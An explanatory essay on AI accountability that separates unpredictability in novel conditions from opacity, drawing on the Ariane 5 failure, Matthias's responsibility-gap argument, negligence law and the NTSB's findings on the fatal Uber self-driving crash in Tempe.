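# Predicting how AI systems behave in new situations, and who answers when they fail

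## What accountability needs, and why unpredictability is a different problem from opacity

Accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) concerns who must answer when an AI system causes harm, whom they must answer to, and what consequences they may face. Courts, auditors and professional bodies have long held people to account for the machines and organisations in their charge. Their judgement usually depends on both what happened and what the people in charge could have expected.

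AI makes both harder to establish. Engineers train most current systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. They run a system on many examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs come close to the ones they want. It is difficult to find the reason for a single output among those numbers, and much of the public argument about AI and accountability has been about this "black box" problem. Unpredictability gets less attention. A trained system can do well in every test and then act in a way nobody expected in novel conditions, meaning inputs, tasks or surroundings unlike those in its training and testing (also called "out of distribution"). An investigator may later work out exactly why it did so, but blame often depends on a separate question, whether anyone could have foreseen it.

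### The parts of accountability

People use the word "accountability" for almost any kind of good behaviour by the powerful. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor, the person or organisation whose conduct is in question, and a forum, which may be a court, a regulator, a parliament or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, from a fine to a ruined reputation. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but AI scholars have widely adopted his definition.

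Openness alone does not meet this definition. A company that posts its test results on a website has been transparent, but nobody in particular has to read them, and bad results need not have consequences. For Bovens, being held to account differs from merely providing information because consequences are possible, whether or not the forum ever imposes any.

The account has to come from those who designed the AI system, bought it or put it to work. The system itself is neither the actor nor the forum. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which applies Bovens's scheme to machine learning, takes up the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 warning that people use the computer as a scapegoat, shifting blame onto it as if it were a moral actor. Many people may have contributed to a system, and an outsider may struggle to tell who did what. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many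 hands.

Explaining, questioning, judging and punishing all come after the event, and Bovens calls accountability retrospective by nature. Yet much of the conduct that a forum examines took place before anything went wrong, when somebody chose to deploy the system, decided which tests it had to pass, and took some precautions but not others. To judge those choices, the forum has to ask what the actor could have known at the time. Bovens also notes that the prospect of hard questions changes behaviour in advance, because actors who expect a bad verdict adjust their plans. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, include this in their account of AI policy by separating a proactive use of accountability, which sets standards and checks systems before any harm, from a reactive use, which seeks explanations and redress afterwards.

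In law and moral philosophy, a harm is foreseeable if a careful person in the actor's position should have anticipated it. According to *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026), liability for damage by an AI system arises when a different decision could have avoided or reduced a foreseeable risk. The paper proposes that the forum ask whether "any available and conceivable diligent method" could have predicted the harm. This standard is stricter than ordinary care. A developer who honestly didn't expect the harm, and whose competitors wouldn't have expected it either, could still fail to meet it if a workable method of prediction existed.

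### Opacity and unpredictability

Opacity is how hard it is to find out why a system produced a given output. Predictability is how well someone can say in advance what a system will do, or whether the result will be acceptable. The two vary separately, and there are systems with every combination of them.

| | Predictable | Unpredictable in novel conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to explain | A simple thermostat: a metal strip bends as the room warms and breaks the heating circuit. | The guidance software of the first Ariane 5 rocket: engineers could read every line, and it failed on a flight path new to it. |
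| Opaque | An anaesthetic gas: doctors still debate how it produces unconsciousness, but they know closely what dose a patient needs. | A learned heat-sensing system that takes a cluster of radiators for people, an error that never appeared in its tests. |

The makers of the Ariane 5 rocket had everything that critics of black boxes ask for, yet it broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a unit that measured the rocket's position and movement. Engineers had carried over the unit's software almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4. One routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. The value had stayed small on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster,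 so the value exceeded that limit and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required. The back-up unit ran identical software and had stopped a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The routine had no purpose after lift-off and was still running only because of a requirement that applied to Ariane 4.

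Everything about this failure was open to inspection. Within about five weeks of starting work, the Board had read the code, recovered both units from the area around the launch site, extracted their memory and reproduced the failure in simulation. It called the chain of events "established beyond reasonable doubt".

The makers had come close to foreseeing the failure. An earlier analysis had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error. The engineers protected four and left three unprotected, reasoning that their values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against a flight path, and the project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. A ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault, and a plain statement of the unit's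 operating limits probably would have too. The failure was therefore unforeseen but foreseeable, and a forum needs to distinguish between the two. Identifying the responsible actor is harder because of the problem of many hands. The supplier had followed its specification, and partners at several contractual levels had jointly decided how to treat the variables.

The anaesthetic gas has its counterpart in AI. Passengers in a self-driving car, Zhou and colleagues point out, can trust it without understanding the software, so long as the weather and the road let them predict whether it will drive safely. Predictability in this sense is no guarantee of quality. A program that sorts customers' complaints and always picks the wrong department is useless and perfectly predictable. An average success rate, for its part, says little about predictability. Zhou and colleagues imagine six self-driving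 cars that all succeed to the same degree, 62.5% on average. One does worse as the road gets more winding, so a passenger who looks at the map knows when to stay at home. Another fails in no pattern that anyone can easily find. (They also give a formal measure of the difference.)

The bottom row of the table shows a similar contrast. Its heat sensor and radiators come from Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, which also describes a targeting camera that might mistake trees for civilians. The two machines may be equally opaque. But if testing had revealed the camera's weakness, soldiers would know to watch for it, whereas soldiers using the heat sensor would have no reason to doubt it until after the shooting.

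Opacity and unpredictability are still related. The US Defense Department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for testers, warns that black-box software and AI components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". Opacity removes one way of predicting a system's behavior, which is to read its rules and work out what it will do next. But as Ariane shows, readable rules help only if somebody works them through for the new setting. Research on the two problems also has different aims. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier version of Zhou and colleagues' paper, says that explainable AI tries to find out what led to a decision, while predictable AI tries to anticipate observable results, such as performance or safety. The same paper notes a hazard in relying on explanations, which is that a language model can imitate the sort of explanation a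 human would give without supplying the real one.

### What there is to predict

Nobody needs to foresee everything an AI system does. A passenger in a self-driving car does not care about each touch of the brakes, and people who ask a program for a poem or a picture want something they could not have specified beforehand. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, observe that limits on predicting AI output even support the view that such output is creative. So calling a system "unpredictable" means little unless we know what someone was trying to predict.

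*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study of military AI for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes three kinds of predictability. Technical predictability is whether a system performs its task as consistently as it did in testing. Operational predictability is whether people can anticipate the system's individual actions in use, which depends on its surroundings as well as on the system itself. The predictability of effects is whether people can anticipate the consequences of those actions.

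A delivery robot that a shop sends across town is technically predictable if it detects kerbs and cars about as often as it did in trials. Its owner may still be unable to say which streets it will take or where it will pause, because the robot is meant to work without anyone planning its route. If it pauses to let a pram go by and blocks the gate of a fire station as an engine is leaving, the detection worked and the pause was right under the robot's rules, but nobody foresaw the effect.

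Cases like the fire station are why the problem needs a broad definition. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, treat predictability as how well somebody can say beforehand what a system will do. Their "predictability problem" covers both correct and incorrect outcomes. They ask whether anyone could have foreseen an outcome at the time of deployment, not whether it follows logically from the way the system works. They argue that even a system whose designers and developers made no mistakes may produce results that are formally correct but unwanted.

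Focusing on deployment suits accountability well, because that is when somebody decides to accept the risk. It also means that removing every bug would not remove the problem. Taddeo and colleagues propose a sliding scale. The higher the impact of the decisions a system supports, the greater the duty of care on those who build and use it, and the lower the risk they may accept. They suggest adapting the established safety principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practical, but concede that this would not be enough by itself.

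### Why learned systems fail in novel conditions

Ariane's engineers at least had a list of seven variables to worry about. The makers of a learned system have no such list, because training fixes only how the system behaves on the examples it gets. Many different rules can give the same results on those examples and different results elsewhere, so nobody can tell from the examples which of these rules the system has acquired.

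Suppose the delivery robot must learn when to cross a road. Its makers record a careful human operator at one crossing and train the robot to copy the operator's choices. The robot detects only whether the light is green and whether other people are crossing. This street has many pedestrians and they all obey the light, so the recordings contain only two situations. The operator goes when the light is green and people are crossing, and waits when the light is red and people are standing still. Four rules fit these recordings perfectly, but they differ in the two situations that the recordings leave out.

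| Rule the robot might have learned | Red light, people crossing anyway | Green light, nobody about |
|---|---|---|
| Cross if the light is green | Waits | Crosses |
| Cross if people are crossing | Crosses | Waits |
| Cross only if both are true | Waits | Waits |
| Cross if either is true | Crosses | Crosses |

If the makers hold back some recordings and test the robot on those, all four rules will score 100%. Recording the same crossing for another year won't tell them any more about which rule the robot uses, because the four rules agree on every case in the extra data. When the shop opens a branch in a town where people cross on red if the road looks clear, the robot will follow them into the road under two of the four rules.

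The number of rules that fit the data grows very quickly with the number of facts. Two yes-or-no facts make four possible situations. The recordings cover two of them and leave two open, so 2 × 2 = 4 rules fit the recordings. Ten such facts, far fewer than a camera image involves, make 1,024 situations. Even if the data covered 1,000 of them, 24 would remain open, and 2²⁴ rules, or nearly 17 million, would fit every example.

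This arithmetic proves less than it may seem to. Learned systems are often very good at handling new cases, and they would be hopeless at it if training picked at random among the rules that fit. Training methods tend to favour some patterns, roughly the simpler ones, and the world is regular enough for that to work much of the time. But simplicity does not help in the robot's case, since "people are crossing" is as simple a rule as "the light is green". Image classifiers have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues list among the failures of current AI the "Clever Hans" effect, named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to small movements by its questioner. A classifier with this fault gives the right answers because of some feature that happened to accompany them in training, and it goes wrong when the feature is missing.

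Data problems of this sort led Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, to conclude that autonomous systems will suffer failures "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". These two properties have different implications for accountability. The philosopher Andreas Matthias has argued that people cannot fairly answer for what a learning machine does when they could not predict it, and a manufacturer may be unable to predict the street on which its robot will go wrong. But a manufacturer that knows its robot will go wrong on some street has foreseen something, and can prepare for it.

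Before the robot goes out, a behavioural test judges it by what it does on chosen inputs, such as a red light with a crowd walking across, without looking inside it. During the journey, a bounded action space, which is a restricted set of actions enforced by something outside the model, could hold the robot at the kerb on every red light, whichever rule it had learned. After an accident, a forum can consult the log, which records the robot's inputs, actions and surroundings as it runs, to find out what colour the light was.

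## The argument that nobody can answer for what nobody could predict

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias begins his argument about learning machines with the usual way of assigning responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer describes in the operating manual what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual can control the machine, so she accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. The same rule applies to a candle, although its "manual" is only common knowledge. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

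A machine that learns while in use upsets this arrangement, Matthias argues. His reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among suitable alternatives.
2. If a machine goes on learning while in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
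3. People who cannot predict what a machine will do do not have enough control over it.
4. Therefore, neither the maker nor the operator is responsible for what the machine does in that situation.

One of his examples is a lift system in an office tower. Its control program learns by trial and error how to shorten the average wait, and it has to keep learning because the traffic keeps changing. If a conference occupies the 34th floor for a week, idle lifts should wait there during that week but not afterwards. In the example, the system leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a business meeting, which costs a lot of money.

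The building's owner would normally answer for a lift that worked as the manual described, but no manual could have covered this behaviour. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since delivery, and may even be able to prove that the average wait will eventually fall to the minimum. But a program that learns by trial and error has to make errors while it learns, and nobody could have predicted this one.

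Matthias says society must either stop using such machines or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. He considers the first option unrealistic because exploring planets, controlling traffic and automating medical diagnosis are too hard for simple programs that people can check. So he wants some way of dealing with the gap through moral practice and legislation. Nearly two decades later, in an interview for The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*, he said the gap was widening into a "responsibility abyss".

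### Testing the premises

The claim that responsibility requires knowledge and control (premise 1) is plausible for blame, but Matthias gives two meanings of "responsible". In the first, a person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked. In the second, she is a fair target for reactions such as resentment and praise. Failing to foresee what a system will do casts doubt only on the second. The lift's manufacturer can still explain why it chose a program that learns while in use, what it tested and what it told the buyer.

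*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account of how people should supervise AI systems that act on their behalf, holds that the person in charge first owes an answer and is open to blame only if that answer fails. She may have an excuse, which admits the fault but shows that it came from ignorance she could not reasonably have been expected to overcome. If Matthias is right, makers of learning machines have this kind of excuse, but they still have to present it to a forum, which can ask whether their ignorance was reasonable.

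Premise 2, that nobody can predict a learning machine, is too strong. Matthias writes that makers are "in principle" unable to do it, but Henrik Skaug Sætra (2021) disagrees in *Confounding Complexity of Machine Action*. His example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves its programmers had not foreseen. A being with greater mental powers could have worked those moves out, so AlphaGo was unpredictable only in practice. This correction only slightly weakens Matthias's argument, because no forum blames people for failing to predict what only a superior being could.

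Matthias grants in a footnote that makers can predict statistically how their machines will behave. They might know, for example, that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance. He dismisses such figures because they don't guarantee against error, but people who answer for dangerous machines have rarely had such a guarantee.

The premise that nobody could predict a system's behaviour also fits some machines better than others. If a lift keeps learning while in use, the system tested on Monday is slightly different from the one running on Friday. A developer who stops training a system before release can at least test the version customers will use, although it may still behave unexpectedly in new conditions.

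Most critics attack the step from "unpredictable" to "uncontrolled" (premise 3). They accept that nobody could foresee the particular act, but point to an earlier decision. Sætra imagines someone who aims a gun at the street and connects it to a program that picks 0 or 1 at random every minute. The gun fires whenever the program picks 1, and one day it kills a passer-by. The owner didn't know when it would fire, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. We also wouldn't excuse an archer who practises in a crowded square and misses the target. Sætra applies the same reasoning to a driver who switches on every automatic feature and starts reading. If the car meets a confusing situation and runs people over, the driver answers for having used it there.

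Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that people in charge of organisations can be culpable if they knowingly deploy an unpredictable system. Their examples are a military commander whose system unlawfully kills civilians and a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. They find the case against technology developers more doubtful, because developers have less say in such decisions. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of a recent statement on English law, told the Law Gazette that in practice there is always "someone who has decided to deploy AI for the purpose".

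Matthias anticipated this reply. He writes in another footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers, but that this is "a different point". He is right that answering for a sale differs from answering for one executive's half-hour wait. But the sale is still conduct that a forum can examine and judge.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives a more sweeping reply. It finds human intention at every layer of a machine-learning system's design and deployment, and uses this to make sense of US court rulings against AI companies. But people can intend a goal without foreseeing how a machine will pursue it. The lift's manufacturer intended a short average wait, and a program can achieve that while leaving one person stranded.

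### Foreseeing the kind of harm

The law of negligence makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. It does not require a forecast of the exact event, but foreseeing that something might go wrong is not enough, because then everyone who sold a complicated machine would be to blame for whatever it did. In *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) compare the rules of several legal systems and report that in common-law countries such as England and the United States, the defendant must have been able to foresee at least the type of harm that occurred.

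Matthias also discusses Sony's robot dog AIBO, which can learn new ways of walking. He imagines an advanced version that learns that galloping saves its battery, and gallops into a small child. He asks whether this is "an unforeseeable development" for which nobody is responsible. Any careful maker of a robot that runs around family homes would have considered that it might hit a child, even if nobody could have foreseen the gallop.

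US courts often use the Hand formula to decide whether a precaution was required. Conduct is negligent if *P* × *L* > *B*, where *P* is the probability of the harm, *L* is the size of the loss and *B* is the cost of preventing it. Suppose each robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring a child, the injury would cost $50,000, and a speed limiter would cost $2 per robot. The expected harm is $50,000 ÷ 10,000 = $5 per robot, which is more than $2, so leaving out the limiter would be negligent.

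Courts in other common-law countries often also count the social usefulness of the conduct (*U*), which changes the test to *P* × *L* > *B* + *U*. If the robot's freedom to run is worth $4, *P* × *L* is $5 and *B* + *U* is $6, so the maker is not negligent.

This calculation requires the statistics that Matthias sets aside. Unpredictability makes *P* hard to estimate but does not make it zero, so a court has to ask how seriously the maker tried to estimate it.

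English lawyers have recently taken a similar view. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which Lavy's team drafted, appeared in July 2026. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), it concludes that existing law can largely cope without a special regime for AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes its position that a developer or deployer of a system that acts autonomously is highly likely to be liable "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

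Much then depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of accident. It could describe the same accident as "the robot ran into a child", which is easy to foresee, or as "the robot taught itself to gallop to save its battery, and ran into a child", which is not. The injured family will argue for the broad description and the maker for the narrow one.

Not all lawyers are as confident as the Taskforce. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* reports that the Law Commission, which officially reviews the law of England and Wales, has considered how defendants might argue that an output nobody predicted breaks the chain of causation between their conduct and the harm.

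Erdélyi and Erdélyi go further and think that some AI failures may be too complex to foresee in the legal sense. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. This is not a strong example, because the researchers deliberately chose wolf pictures with snow and husky pictures without it, and a careful developer can look for a fault that researchers can produce on purpose.

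### What Matthias's defenders can answer

Sætra also objects that accepting the excuse would create a moral hazard, where people take more risks because others bear the consequences. If unpredictability excused designers, they would have less reason to build systems that people can understand, and some reason to call a system unpredictable even when it was not.

This is persuasive as a point about policy, but Matthias's argument is about justice. His defenders can say that blaming someone for what she could not control, in order to make other people careful, is the injustice he wants to avoid. This objection would not trouble Sætra much, because he regards responsibility for machines as a political question and follows the political philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that punishment exists to correct behaviour.

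Excusing ignorance only when the actor took proper steps to find out would reduce the hazard without giving up Matthias's principle. Zhou and colleagues' test, whether any workable method could have predicted the harm, would do this, so a company could not gain by choosing not to investigate.

Matthias's defenders have a better answer to the random gun, which is that people often have good reasons to deploy a fallible machine, while nobody has a good reason to set up such a gun. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms, which are usually less dangerous. Suppose it tells a healthy patient that he has cancer. Everyone foresaw that such errors would happen, and someone can answer for the decision to use the program. But if no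 safer alternative existed and the clinic gave proper warning, that decision was right, and there may be nobody to blame for the serious harm the patient has suffered.

So the appeal to deployment narrows Matthias's gap but doesn't close it. The remaining gap may not be new, or even troubling. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss the view of the philosophers Simpson and Müller that bridges and buildings also sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that we accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They object that we roughly know what reasonable precautions are for a bridge, but people disagree about what they are for AI. They also worry about leaving the standard to engineers, who may honestly believe they did all anyone could expect when the public would disagree.

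The philosopher John Danaher even sees some advantage in responsibility gaps. In the same Irish Times article, he cites doctors who had to decide which Covid patients would get a ventilator, a tragic choice that can leave a moral stain on whoever makes it. Matthias was unconvinced and thought that letting an AI system decide was worse than rolling dice, because dice are at least random, while people can mistake the system's obscurity for impartiality.

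### Four gaps, and which of them prediction could close

Unlike Matthias, who writes as if there were a single responsibility gap, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find at least four, with different causes. The last column of the table lists what their account implies for prediction.

| Gap | What is missing | Would better prediction close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it is fair to blame for a wrong | Largely. People who could foresee the harm lose the excuse that nobody could have known. |
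| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another, as when a doctor cannot explain a diagnosis that an AI system supplied | Hardly. The doctor may know that the system is reliable and still have no reasons to give the patient. |
| Public accountability | An explanation that citizens can get from a public agency, as when a private contractor will not say how its welfare software works | Hardly. Secrecy and outsourcing cause much of this gap. |
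| Active responsibility | Engineers, managers and users who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to carry it out | Partly. A forecast can tell them what to prevent, but it cannot make them care. |

Prediction would help most with the culpability gap, which is the subject of Matthias's argument. Even there, the problem of many hands could remain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe an automated car that involves a driver, a manufacturer, separate suppliers of software and machine learning, and several public agencies. Each may know something relevant without any of them knowing enough to foresee the crash.

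They therefore propose a condition called "tracing". For each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using it should understand what the system can and cannot do, and know that others may rightly hold her responsible. Prediction can supply much of the understanding, and the rest depends on how an organisation assigns its jobs.

Explaining how the system works is no substitute, as the Ariane failure showed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient to close the responsibility gaps. They add that perhaps only a few specialists can understand a very complex system, and then only slowly and after the event.

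### Who is to blame, and who must pay

Someone who is harmed may want to know both who is to blame and who must compensate them. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that the two questions require different information and that answering one does not answer the other.

Suppose the galloping robot dog breaks the child's wrist. Whether the maker is to blame depends on what it knew or should have known. Did it test what happened when the robot changed its gait? Had other owners complained? If no careful maker could have anticipated any such collision, blaming this one would be unfair.

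Who pays the hospital bill is a separate question. To answer it, we need to know whether the robot caused the injury and who must pay for such injuries. If makers must pay for all injuries their robots cause, the maker owes the same amount whether or not anyone foresaw the gallop. Some laws impose liability without fault in roughly this way, as a later section on European law explains.

Foresight can still matter to compensation. A family that has to sue for negligence must show that the maker could have foreseen this kind of harm. Erdélyi and Erdélyi think foreseeability matters even to strict liability, which requires no fault, because the law imposes this liability on people who can control a source of danger. But the role of foresight depends on particular legal rules, and lawmakers can choose different ones.

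Matthias describes an ordinary remote-controlled vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost collectively, through such means as taxes and insurance. Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose a similar approach for AI, with guarantee schemes modelled on those of the financial system. The schemes would compensate people who had little or no chance of suing successfully because the harm was unforeseeable, or because a lawsuit was too costly or complex. The AI industry would provide at least part of the money.

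A fund like this would solve the practical problem of paying the hospital bill, but not the other problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating compensation as a complete solution, because a rich company may pay and carry on as before. Liability rules also don't address risky conduct that has not yet caused provable harm.

### Whether accountability needs an explanation

If blame depends on foresight but compensation does not, why should anyone insist on explaining an AI system's outputs? Some philosophers think nobody should, so long as the system is reliable. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, makes the strongest case against them, partly because he starts from their own concern for good outcomes.

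When an AI system is used for an important decision, a person usually checks its output, but people are bad at knowing when to trust it. Buijsman cites an experiment in which participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They scored 53.9%, while people without help scored 55.5%. When participants disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. In another study, professional recruiters did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort. Good explanations might show people when to rely on a system and when to overrule it.

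The evidence for that hope is thin. Buijsman concedes that common explanation tools bring little or no improvement, although a few studies found that explanations designed for the particular task did reduce overreliance. His argument about mistakes is stronger. Someone who receives an adverse decision may accept all the facts but want to dispute the reasoning, and they cannot do that if nobody can say what it was. Developers will also find it hard to fix a system if they do not know why it failed. Both points concern accountability directly, because a forum cannot question an actor's reasons if the actor has none to give.

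In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) reply that we should ask for a justification instead. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An appeal judge reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without trying to discover what went on in the trial judge's mind. Similarly, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney needs to know whether his place is defensible, given his medical need, his chances and the fairness of the whole queue.

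They argue that he cannot learn this from popular explanation programs. Such a program typically builds a simpler model that imitates the original's behaviour near one case, then reports how the simpler model produced its output. That explanation is a rationalisation and need not match what happened inside the original.

This is a serious criticism of current explanations, but one of the critics' own examples suggests that looking inside an algorithm can still be useful. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs that ranks patients lower if they drive red sports cars. They say that understanding this algorithm would destroy our trust in it, so understanding does not guarantee trust. That is true, but understanding the algorithm would also reveal the fault. Someone who saw only a respectable justification for each patient's place might never notice that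 cars affected the ranking.

Babic and colleagues also say that if an algorithmic decision is unjustified, the people responsible for it are blameworthy. This doesn't address Matthias's question about failures nobody could predict. A hospital might discover an unjustified pattern in its queue that no reasonable check would have revealed beforehand. It should correct the queue at once, but whether it deserves blame depends on what it could have known.

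In practice the two positions are closer than they look, because Buijsman does not want to ban opaque systems. He thinks it is the final decision that has to be explicable. He describes a health insurer whose AI system automatically approves straightforward claims. Employees assess all the others without any AI advice, so every customer whose claim is rejected can get the actual reasons from the person who rejected it. He also accepts that the argument from outcomes no longer counts against an opaque system that clearly produces better results despite being difficult to oversee.

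Explanations of past failures can also help predict new ones. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. The likely cause was the moon's shape and colour. Anyone who knows that can expect trouble from other round, orange objects, and a maker that fails to test for them can no longer say that nobody could have known.

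## Two car crashes: Uber's test car in Tempe and Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo

After two fatal car crashes in the United States, the central issue was what the company could have known. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber, the ride-hailing company, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. It was the country's first death involving a self-driving vehicle, according to AP's *NTSB Releases Report on Fatal Self-Driving Accident* (2019). Thirteen months later, in Key Largo, Florida, a Tesla killed Naibel Benavides Leon while its driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Both cars recorded the seconds before impact in detail.

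### What the Uber car recorded

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents for the US government, but it cannot punish anyone. Uber gave the board a full set of data from the trip.

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, which used radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 on a Sunday evening, the car was in the right-hand lane of a street with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the median on the car's left, where there was no crosswalk. The investigators reconstructed what the system detected as she crossed.

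| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Changes several times between vehicle and unknown object | Changes between standing still and along the left lane |
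| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane; an emergency, but the system holds back from braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alarm sounds and the system plans a gentle slowdown |
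| 0.02 | 39.0 | (none given) | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The system detected Herzberg early and tracked her until the end, but it never predicted that she would walk across the road. It based its predictions on the typical goal of each class of object and on the object's previously detected positions. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded the earlier positions. With only one position, it could not calculate speed or direction, so it went back to predicting that the object would stand still. If the classification then stayed the same for a moment, the system assigned the object the usual goal of its class, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane is to travel along that lane.

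The system could sometimes predict that a person would cross away from a crosswalk if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, this was because there was no crosswalk where she was crossing, and "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

Uber had also restricted what the system could do in an emergency. When it detected one, it waited one second before braking, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

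The car was about 110 metres from the point of impact when it first detected Herzberg, which was enough room to stop. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. From 44 mph, or about 20 metres per second, this gives a stopping distance of 20² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 29 metres. A limit on how quickly the braking could build up increases this to about 42 metres. By the time the system detected an emergency, about 22 metres remained.

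Part of the failure remains unexplained because the timeline does not show why the classification kept changing, but the investigators did not need to know this to find the fault. Anyone designing such a system could have expected some objects to change class and asked what would happen to their recorded positions. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep those positions when an object's class changed.

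### What Uber could have foreseen

Pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk are an ordinary hazard of city driving. Tempe had put four no-crossing signs on the median, near a decorative brick area that looked like a path. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. In the company's favour, the city had no record of a pedestrian injury on that stretch in ten years. But that record came mostly from human drivers, who generally brake for people in the road, so it gave little reason to expect the same from a system that made no allowance for jaywalkers.

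Uber employed operators because it expected its software to fail in some way. The NTSB concluded that Uber "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of the system's limitations. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), the company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also arranged for Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever the Uber system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

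Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are somewhat optimistic, since Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. They still suggest that Uber removed a useful safeguard without replacing it.

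The remaining operator was watching a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been paying attention. It also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine when they rarely have to intervene. A camera inside the car filmed her throughout, but Uber rarely used such recordings to check on its operators.

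Fortune also reported that Uber's revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Any developer can make such a claim about a crash it has already studied. But developers could have learned without a fatal crash that a moving object's past positions help predict its next one.

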